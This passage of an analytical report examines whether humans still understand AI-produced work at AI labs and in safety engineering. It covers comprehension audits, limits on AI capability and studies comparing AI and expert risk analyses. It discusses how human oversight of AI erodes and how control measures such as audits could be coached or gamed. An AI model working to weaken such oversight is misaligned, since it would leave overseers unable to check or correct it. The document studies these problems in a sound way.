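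Outsiders can see less of what happens inside the leading laboratories. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that the company released to help the public follow the pace of AI development. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. These figures show who did the work, but not how much of it the supervisors understood.

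Some AI laboratory staff say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts a visit to OpenAI by Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Engineers there scrolled through an AI-written kernel, a program that runs calculations on a graphics processor. They knew the hardware well, but according to Nanos they had no idea what the code did.

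Nobody knows how typical these few remarks are. Nanos also said that the kernels were correct and ran very well, and doubted that people needed to reason deeply about such code. Leaving a kernel unread is fairly safe, because engineers can compare its output with that of a slower program they trust. Programmers long ago stopped reading most of the machine code their compilers produce, but specialists understand how compilers work and can explain the output when something goes wrong. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks" and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is more troubling, because somebody needs to understand the system most when it breaks.

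### Whether people lose skill

The best evidence on skill comes from the programming experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant, which was able to write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

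Engineers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who had not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Anthropic reports that engineers who let it write or repair their code averaged below 40 percent, while those who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged at least 65 percent. But each group had only two to seven people, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that asking questions protects learning.

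The experiment is also weak evidence about Bainbridge's operators, because it measured what people failed to learn in an hour, while her operators lose skills over years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is closer to her case. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22 percent afterwards. This was not a randomized trial, so something other than the AI aid might explain the drop. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses field data on programmers and reports a real difference between cohorts in how they practise. The difference is consistent with AI use, but the paper's tests do not establish that AI caused it.

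### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for laboratories that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would examine how well people understand their own work. An auditor would pick a contribution, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, and call in the people responsible for it at short notice. The meeting would last about ninety minutes and resemble the oral defence of a thesis. The contributors could use AI to find and display files, but would have to answer the questions themselves.

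No single person has to know everything. For each important aspect, at least one contributor must understand it to the required depth:

- *Deep understanding* covers the design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it. Somebody must be able to answer any question about these.
- *Familiarity* covers the main findings and the analysis of results. Somebody must show that they have considered these properly.
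- *Limited understanding* covers the inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour. Contributors need to know only as much about these as the field does.

An invented example in the paper shows how an audit could expose a gap in a team's understanding. The team has built software that tests many versions of an AI model and automatically passes on the best one. The team leader describes the system well. An auditor then asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the leader says that the software leaves it out of the ranking. But a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, nobody in the room knows whether one ever has, and the team fails the audit.

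After a failure, the laboratory must pause all releases, including internal ones, that depend on the contribution until the auditors have verified that someone understands it. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. The contributors can appeal, but the pause continues during an appeal. They face no personal penalty, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

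Auditors can keep the number of meetings down by sampling. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, and auditors pick *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random sampling can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it is likely to miss a single dangerous contribution. In a laboratory with 1,000 contributions, 17 random audits have a 1.7 percent chance of including any particular one, so auditors would also have to choose some contributions for their importance.

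Sampling saves the auditors more time than it saves the contributors. If four people attend each of the 17 meetings, the meetings take about 100 hours of staff time. But the staff don't know which contributions the auditors will choose, so they have to understand them all. With 500 contributions a quarter and 20 hours to understand each, that takes 10,000 hours. The audits are meant to make staff do this work, but it takes far more time than the meetings.

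No laboratory has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the laboratory's. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy.

The invented refrigerant might well pass an audit of this kind. Its chemists can explain how they chose, made and tested the blend. They can't explain why the fourth compound matters, but nobody in the field can, so the auditors would not expect them to, just as they would not expect anyone to explain the inner workings of AI models. The audits guard against people understanding less than others in their field could. A regulator who also worries about what nobody understands would need a further rule, such as a limit on sales.

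### Other ways to require understanding

*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a *cognitive integrity threshold*, the minimum a supervisor has to understand for supervision to mean anything, and divides it into three abilities. A supervisor must be able to find faults in the AI system's output beyond checking that it looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognize when to stop and call for help. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. For instance, a doctor need not diagnose every patient unaided, but must be able to list possible diagnoses and spot a contradiction in the chart.

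They would regularly test these abilities without AI, for example by planting a bug for a programmer to diagnose. If supervisors fail, the institution should redesign the work, narrow the supervisors' role or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it, rather than keep blaming people for decisions they cannot judge.

Lin and colleagues also expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. This is plausible because a supervisor who understands very little can get by until something unusual happens. But they don't measure where the threshold lies, and they leave each field to work out its own. Bodkin and colleagues present their audits, which carry consequences, as a way to apply the idea at AI laboratories.

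Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is already law, but it requires less. Makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, override them and stop them. The article also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for what it missed. It does not specify how much overseers must understand, and it does not require an examination. *The European commitment to human-centered technology* argues that Article 14's requirements are hard to put into practice without a thorough understanding of human limitations. Putting a qualified person in charge may not be enough either. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions drew radiologists of all experience levels towards a wrong diagnosis. Like the House of Lords committee's rule, Article 14 covers AI systems but does not clearly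 cover the designs they produce.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, a computer science conference, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to have a video in which an author explains the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* gives the programme committee's reason, which is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800.

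The video rule covers every paper, whereas auditors examine only a sample. But an author can rehearse a video and let AI write the script, and nobody interrupts with a question. In the invented audit, the team leader's opening description was fine, and only a follow-up question revealed the gap, so a video probably wouldn't have revealed it.

### Limiting the AI instead

All these rules require people to keep up with AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

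Such limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. Suppose a model predicts a text one word at a time and gives its three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

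Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way.

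Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at guessing the next word, long before any model could do a chemist's job.

A limit on AI systems' ability would address only part of the problem, even if ability could be measured perfectly. It could keep AI from producing designs that no expert could follow, but a system no cleverer than a chemist can still propose 1,000 blends a year to a firm that can check 50. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does.

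### Delay, coached answers and rivals

Any rule that requires people to understand a design before using it will delay some good designs. Lin and colleagues reply that many checks can be light, with the demanding ones reserved for cases that are new, uncertain or high-stakes. This addresses the complaint about everyday inconvenience better than the one about lost benefits. A month's pause after a failed audit could lead to more than 800 deaths if it delayed a drug that prevents 10,000 a year, but only about eight if it delayed a refrigerant that prevents 100. Auditors could let doctors use such a drug while the team works to understand it.

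People may also learn to pass an audit without understanding the design. A chemist who expected one could memorize model answers from an AI system. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and follow-up questions to prevent this, and they tell auditors to look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. Lumbroso's proposal could supply some of that evidence by having whoever makes an important choice record what would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. A chemist might write, "We chose this seal because it swelled by less than 2 percent in oil, and would have rejected it above 5." An auditor could later compare that note with how the firm treated other seals. AI could write such notes too, but testing them could expose false ones.

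Cramming still has some value. A chemist who spends the night before an audit learning how the seals might fail knows it by morning. The earlier approval was still meaningless, because the chemist signed it without this knowledge, but the firm now has someone who can help if the seals fail.

The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because a laboratory that pauses after each failed audit may lose its lead to one that never holds audits. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has said a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. Bodkin and colleagues hope that laboratories will accept audits voluntarily at first and that governments will then require them. Some laboratories have moved in that direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, and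 OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but neither company has promised to let the evaluators test what its staff understand. A law in one country also would not bind laboratories in another.

Rivals who skip checks are less of a problem where someone can exclude them. An author who refuses to make a video can't publish at the conference, and a foreign manufacturer that skips an audit can't sell its refrigerant in a country that requires one. Nobody has that power over the models AI laboratories use internally, so a rule for those models would need either an agreement among the laboratories or governments willing to enforce it.

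## How AI risk analyses compare with those of human experts

A regulator who can keep a refrigerant off the market until someone has analysed its risks must still decide whose analysis to accept. AI systems can write a risk analysis in minutes, while a team of engineers may need months. In studies comparing the two, the results depend a good deal on which part of the work the researchers gave to the AI.

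A risk analysis starts with *hazard analysis*, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs. Estimation then puts numbers on the hazards found. Suppose a hospital's cooling plant leaks once in twenty years on average, and the fan that should clear the gas fails to start once in a thousand attempts. A leak that the fan doesn't clear should then happen about once in 20,000 years. But a hazard that nobody listed gets no estimate, which has the same effect as calling it impossible.

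### Searching for hazards in a cooling plant

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, developed a hazard analysis method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It assumes that many accidents happen while every part is working as designed, because the parts interact badly. It has four steps, shown here for a hospital cooling plant that contains the invented refrigerant:

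1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts list what people want to avoid, such as injuries or a hospital without cooling. They then list hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that refrigerant gas collects in a room with people in it.
2. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. Here, a control program switches a fan on and off using readings from a leak detector, and a technician can override the program.
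3. **Unsafe control actions.** They ask four questions about every command: whether harm could follow from not giving it, from giving it, from giving it at the wrong time, or from stopping it too soon or too late. The program might not start the fan during a leak. It might start the fan while the outlet faces an open ward window, start it only after gas has reached the corridor, or stop it while gas still lies near the floor.
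4. **Loss scenarios.** They ask why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the program might not start the fan because the detector recognizes only the original blend, and by the eighth year the leaking gas is something else.

In that last scenario, the detector, the program and the fan all work as designed. STPA makes the analysts ask why the detector might miss a leak, but somebody still has to know or suspect that the blend could change.

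The lists get long quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 commands. With four types of unsafe action per command and four types of scenario per unsafe action, there are 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios to list. At ten minutes each, these 400 items would take about 67 hours, which helps explain why engineers would like AI to draft them.

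The process industries use another method, the Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP). A team divides a plant into sections and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. Under "more temperature at the compressor outlet", for example, the team lists possible causes, consequences and safeguards in a worksheet.

### Polling experts in rounds

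Some probabilities, such as how often a common type of fan fails to start, come from records. Nobody has records of how the invented blend ages, so a regulator would have to ask experts.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a standard way to do this. Suppose a facilitator asks eight chemists how likely the plant's seals are to fail within fifteen years. Each chemist answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague, and the chemists revise their answers. One chemist's worry about warm copper might raise everyone's estimate in the next round. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

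Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study usually takes three to four months. A US government assessment of five nuclear power plants needed several hundred experts and took years. Lorenz and Fritz therefore used language models for every role, including facilitator. Each cybersecurity panel consisted of five copies of one model, each instructed to imitate a different professional, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

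### How accurate the estimates were

Nobody knows the true probability that a ransomware attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on the known success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result, showed the panel the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number.

With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panelists, the correlation between estimated and true success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other agents' results would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well, but Llama-4 Maverick's correlation was only 0.74 on one set of tasks.

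The models were probably not reproducing memorized results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked them for the results on one set of tasks without showing them any data, GPT-5.1's error rose from 4.5 points to 18.9 and Claude Opus 4.1's from 4.9 to 13.4.

These are good results on a fairly easy problem. One panelist placed GPT-4o between a model that had scored 60 percent and one that had scored 22.5 percent, and estimated about 30 percent. A chemist estimating the life of a seal in the invented blend has no similar cases to compare it with, because the blend doesn't behave like other refrigerants. The panelists also answered these questions in a single round, so the high correlations don't show whether discussion among AI panelists helps.

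The panelists were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each gave a range of plausible values, but the range contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A regulator who treated a panelist's highest plausible value as the worst case would often be too optimistic.

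### How close the estimates came to people's

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. In one of these, from March 2025, Malcolm Murray, Henry Papadatos and colleagues asked two panels of security experts how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

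The two human panels, however, differed by 16.6 points. If GPT-5.1 was 5 points from Panel A, it must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B on average. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to estimate more risk than Panel A, and Panel B tended to estimate less, so Claude and Panel B may have been almost 30 points apart. Whether an AI panel agrees with the experts here therefore depends mostly on which experts the researchers recruited.

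The models did worse on a question about sea level. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published experts' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. Under strong warming, the experts' median estimate for 2050 was 120 millimetres, while both models' medians were about 65. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's. The models didn't reproduce the experts' answers even though their training data could have included Bamber's study.

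One clear advantage of AI panels is that researchers can run them again. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice measurements made after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28 percent. A human panel would have had to reconvene, and its members might have kept to their earlier answers.

### A mistake that two models shared

In the third study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, nine human experts had estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on smaller firms. One question concerned the average ransom. The worksheet said that 30 percent of victims pay, and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The study meant the amount that paying victims hand over, and the human experts answered accordingly. But four of the five GPT-5.1 panelists also counted the victims who pay nothing, which gives

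0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

and so did four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 panelists. The wording was ambiguous, so their reading wasn't unreasonable. But models from two different companies had made the same choice at the same rate, and no human expert had.

Discussion made this worse for Claude Opus 4.1. The facilitator's summary mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. That expert, the only panelist who had read the question as intended, then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, noting, "I was an outlier on the high side". The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had understood the question differently.

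None of the reasons that the Claude panelists submitted mentioned the calculation, so anyone who read only those reasons would have missed the problem. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the models' reasoning traces, the working text that a model produces before its answer. When they reworded the question, all ten panelists started within 6 percent of $550,000.

Giving the panelists different characters did little to make them independent. In this study, estimates from two characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after discussion. When different models played the same character, the average difference was 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after discussion. If five AI panelists running on the same model converge on one number, a regulator should not count that as five independent opinions, and would learn more from adding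 a second company's model.

### Small differences that multiply

The ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), compared its nine experts with an AI panel of five characters played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It broke the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

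For probabilities, the AI estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Analysts multiply these factors to get the total risk, so the gaps multiply too. If the AI estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the human ones, the total is an eighth of the human total. In the study, the calculated increase in total risk from AI was sometimes less than a tenth as large with the AI panel's numbers as with the experts'.

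The AI panelists also varied less than the human experts and were less consistent about their uncertainty. They sometimes estimated a smaller increase in risk from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, although the instructions said that the more capable system could do everything the less capable one could. The human experts also made odd mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI help, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

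Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11. The table shows the final medians for attackers with the most capable AI system. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Source of the estimate | Attackers | Attempts per attacker each year | Attempts each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
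| Nine human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower quantities than these experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave far higher ones. The two teams used different instructions, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a regulator can't correct an AI panel's estimates by assuming that they are always too high or always too low. No one knows whether the human experts were right, either.

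### Lower ratings for the same security measures

In another comparison, every AI model's average risk rating was lower than the human average. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) described an imaginary supplier's answers to 18 questions about its security, such as whether it has a process for recovering data. Fifty professionals and five AI models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. The professionals' average was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94.

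The correlation between the two sets of average ratings was 0.81, so the models mostly agreed with the professionals about which answers were more worrying. But correlation doesn't reflect a constant gap between ratings. If professionals rate three risks at 3, 5 and 7 and a model rates them at 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1. The gap matters when someone acts on the ratings. A firm that investigated every answer with an average rating of 3 or more would investigate 17 of the 18 answers using the professionals' ratings, but only three using the models'.

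Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimated the risk. That may be right, and the senior professionals' average was higher still, at 3.87. But the supplier was invented, so there was no true level of risk to compare the ratings with. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap between people and models. Only 21 of the 50 worked mainly in information security. The professionals may have rated the risks higher because they have learned to distrust what suppliers write about themselves. If so, the models' mistake was to take the questionnaire at face value, but the study can't settle this.

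### The quality of AI-written hazard lists

The results on hazard lists are worse, at least for the models that researchers have tested. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o from 2024, the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and compared their HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four worksheets scored above 86 percent for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid.

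A worksheet can look right and still be wrong because a single word can reverse its meaning. For example, "The closed valve lowers the pressure upstream" should read "raises" instead of "lowers". The safeguards in the AI worksheets also relied heavily on procedures, such as instructions to operators, which fail when an operator is busy or absent.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) describe a newer system that fills in about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They want engineers to use the time saved for critical review. If an engineer needed five minutes to judge each row, the review would take nearly 17 hours. If only a third of the rows were valid, as in the better results from Lee and colleagues, the engineer would end up with about 67 valid rows. Liang and Sin don't report what share of the rows were valid, and they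 note that few industrial HAZOP studies are available to test against.

AI systems had similar trouble with STPA. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) describes a test in which researchers sent ChatGPT 78 queries about three versions of a system, and two reviewers sorted the text of its answers by whether it was correct and useful. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64 percent of the answers contained useful information. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyze an automatic braking system and the management of electricity demand, and judged that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention.

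Workshop slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), show one common error. When asked for a satellite's hazards, ChatGPT kept listing broken components, such as a processing unit that fails to carry out commands. STPA starts from dangerous states of the whole system because a list of broken components leaves out accidents in which nothing breaks. In the cooling plant, such a list would include a broken leak detector but not a working one that can't detect the gas.

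Siddique also reports a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and one other method on their own, and found weaknesses in both models' analyses.

The choice of model also greatly affects the length of the list. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of a command and a type of unsafe action, so that a model can't skip any. They ran it with models from five companies on a braking system, a medical pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. Since the tool supplies the blank entries,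 the difference must come from how many commands each model put in the control structure or how many entries it marked as not applicable.

Tetteh and colleagues did not have experts check which entries were valid, so a longer list may not be a better one. But a manufacturer that used only GPT-4o would not have known that another model would list four times as many entries. Running most of the models again with different random settings gave lists of similar length, so repeating the analysis with the same model wouldn't have revealed the gap either.

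None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The most recent model tested was Claude Opus 4.8, which Tetteh and colleagues used in a separate experiment where the tool analysed its own design. They had already derived eight safeguards for tools of this kind, such as keeping a log of every request to a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together raised all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version raised three. The researchers used a keyword search to determine whether an analysis had raised a safeguard, which is a rough measure. Still, the result suggests that better models find more safeguards, so the finding that a model gets two-thirds of its HAZOP scenarios wrong may not apply to models from late 2026.

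### AI reviews of safety cases

Before a regulator approves a dangerous system, its makers often have to submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. For the cooling plant, the main claim might be that nobody in the hospital will breathe a harmful amount of gas. It would be supported by smaller claims about the detector, the fan and the pipes, which would be supported by test results.

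Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. Reviewers who can't find the argument in so much material may end up commenting on the presentation.

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into rules and had four models apply them to cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others, and some of their comments were too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed.

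The reviews were scored for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could score well on all three and still omit a critical flaw, such as a gas detector that can no longer recognize its target gas after eight years. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to put known flaws into safety cases and count how many the models miss.

### What agreement with experts shows

Most of these studies use human experts as the standard because there is nothing better. Siddique gives three reasons why hazard analysis has no answer key:

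- The right answer depends on where people use the system. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor problem in a supervised factory and a critical one in the home of someone with dementia.
- Nobody can confirm before a system is in use that a list of hazards is complete.
- Experts legitimately disagree. Five experienced engineers who analyse one system will divide it up in five different ways.

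Researchers can write an answer key for familiar situations, but the resulting test covers only hazards they already knew. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tests models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and finds that current models fall far short of the reliability that safe laboratory work requires.

Past accidents are a limited standard for the same reason. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) had AI models write accident scenarios and scored their realism by how closely they resembled real incident reports. This filters out nonsense, but it also penalizes scenarios that are true and new. In 1950, for example, a scenario in which refrigerant gas destroys ozone in the stratosphere would have received a low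 score.

An AI system that disagrees with experts about well-understood hazards is probably wrong, so agreement on those hazards is a sensible minimum requirement. This agreement is much weaker evidence that the system is right about hazards the experts might have missed.

A calculation that ecologists use to count fish shows why. Suppose a team of experts lists 40 real hazards of the cooling plant and an AI system lists 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The AI system found 24 of the experts' 40, or 60 percent. If it finds 60 percent of all hazards, its 30 imply a total of

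30 / 0.6 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 different hazards, so an estimated total of 50 leaves about four undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent. Suppose the plant has 80 hazards, and 30 of them involve a kind of chemistry that neither the experts nor the AI system knows about. The experts and the AI system could still produce these same two lists, and the calculation would still give 50. Greater overlap would lower the estimate of undiscovered hazards, whether the overlap came from thorough searches or from a shared blind spot.

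Models are likely to miss the same risks that experts miss, because models learn from what experts publish. Lorenz and Fritz partly addressed this by choosing two studies published after their models' training data ended, so the models can't have copied those experts' answers. But the models were still trained on many of the papers and textbooks that the experts had read. An AI system trained on everything that refrigerant chemists had written by 1950 would have judged CFCs safe, as those chemists did.

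### Telling shared knowledge from shared error

To separate the two, researchers need questions that experts often get wrong and that have answers nobody has published. Suppose a laboratory ages seals in 40 new refrigerant blends for a year and keeps the results secret. Experts and two AI systems receive the same description of each blend and predict whether its seals will survive. The laboratory then reveals the results and separates the 20 blends that behaved as the textbooks predict from the 20 that didn't. The results might look like this:

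| | Correct on 20 textbook blends | Correct on 20 surprising blends | Correct overall | Same answer as the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18 | 6 | 60% | |
| System A | 18 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| System B | 16 | 14 | 75% | about 58% |

System A reproduces the experts' judgments, including their mistakes, so it adds nothing to them. System B is slightly worse on the textbook blends but much better on the surprising ones. The 58 percent figure assumes that System B's mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. A regulator who ranked the systems by agreement with experts would choose System A.

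The researchers could also change one fact in a description, such as whether a compound reacts with copper, and see whether the prediction changes. A system that gives the same answer either way is probably repeating a general belief about refrigerants. Lorenz and Fritz ran a similar check by hiding the names of the AI agents. On two of their three sets of tasks, the panels' correlation with the true results fell below zero, so the panels had been using what they knew about those agents.

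To compare lists of hazards, researchers could use products whose dangers became known only after the AI system's training ended, and for which the experts' original analyses still exist. They would count how many of the hazards that the experts missed appear on the AI system's list. They would also have to limit the list's length, since a list of 10,000 hazards would include nearly everything. Siddique points out that companies often keep incident records private for fear of lawsuits, so the material would be difficult to get.

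None of the comparisons with experts was designed this way. The ransom question came closest, by accident, because the researchers could afterwards establish the intended reading and see that two models had departed from it together. The refrigerant test would take more work and time, as somebody has to make the blends and wait a year. It also couldn't show directly whether an AI system can foresee a seal failure in the sixth year. But if a system had predicted many of the one-year surprises, its warning about the sixth year would be worth considering.

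## Whether matching human conclusions is enough

In most of the studies that compared AI risk analyses with experts', the experts worked without seeing the AI's answers. In ordinary practice, experts often see those answers first. For example, a firm may hand its engineer an AI-written hazard list and ask for corrections. If the engineer agrees with the list, that may be because the list is good or because reading it first influenced the engineer's judgment.

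### How a draft narrows the search

Siddique uses the term *competence shadow* for the way an AI draft limits what its readers think of, and describes four causes. Suppose the draft for the hospital's cooling plant lists a dozen broken parts, such as a fan that won't start. The list frames the problem, so the engineer can more easily think of a thirteenth broken part than of a working gas detector that can't recognize the decayed blend. The engineer also gives most of their attention to checking the listed hazards, because that task is limited and has visible progress, while a search for missing hazards may turn up nothing. An engineer who does think of the detector may doubt their own judgment because the draft omits it, and leave it off the final list. Finally, managers who have watched a draft appear in minutes may shorten the analysis, for example from 40 hours to 24.

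Framing, attention and self-doubt can all lead to automation bias. Siddique cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a simulated flight. Those with a fairly reliable computer aid often missed events that the aid did not flag, while those without an aid noticed nearly all of them.

Siddique gives each cause a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it does no harm, and multiplies them. The values are 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for confidence and 0.6 for time:

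s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

So an engineer who has read the draft keeps about a tenth of the usual chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed. If the AI finds a share *a* of all hazards, and the engineer would find a share *h* alone, the share they find when the engineer reads the draft first is

a + (1 − a) × s × h

Suppose the AI finds 60 percent and the engineer would find 70 percent alone. The formula gives

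0.6 + 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.7 ≈ 0.63

The AI lists 60 of 100 hazards. Working alone, the engineer would have found 28 of the other 40, but after reading the AI's draft, the engineer finds only about three of them. Together they find about 63, so the firm would have done better without the AI.

If the engineer and the AI instead work separately and then combine their lists, they miss a hazard only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, they find

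1 − (1 − h)(1 − a) = 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88

Siddique's version of this formula also allows for shared blind spots. It assumes that the analysts' misses go together for a fraction *ρ* of hazards, and that everyone misses a share *b* of those:

1 − ρb − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)(1 − a)

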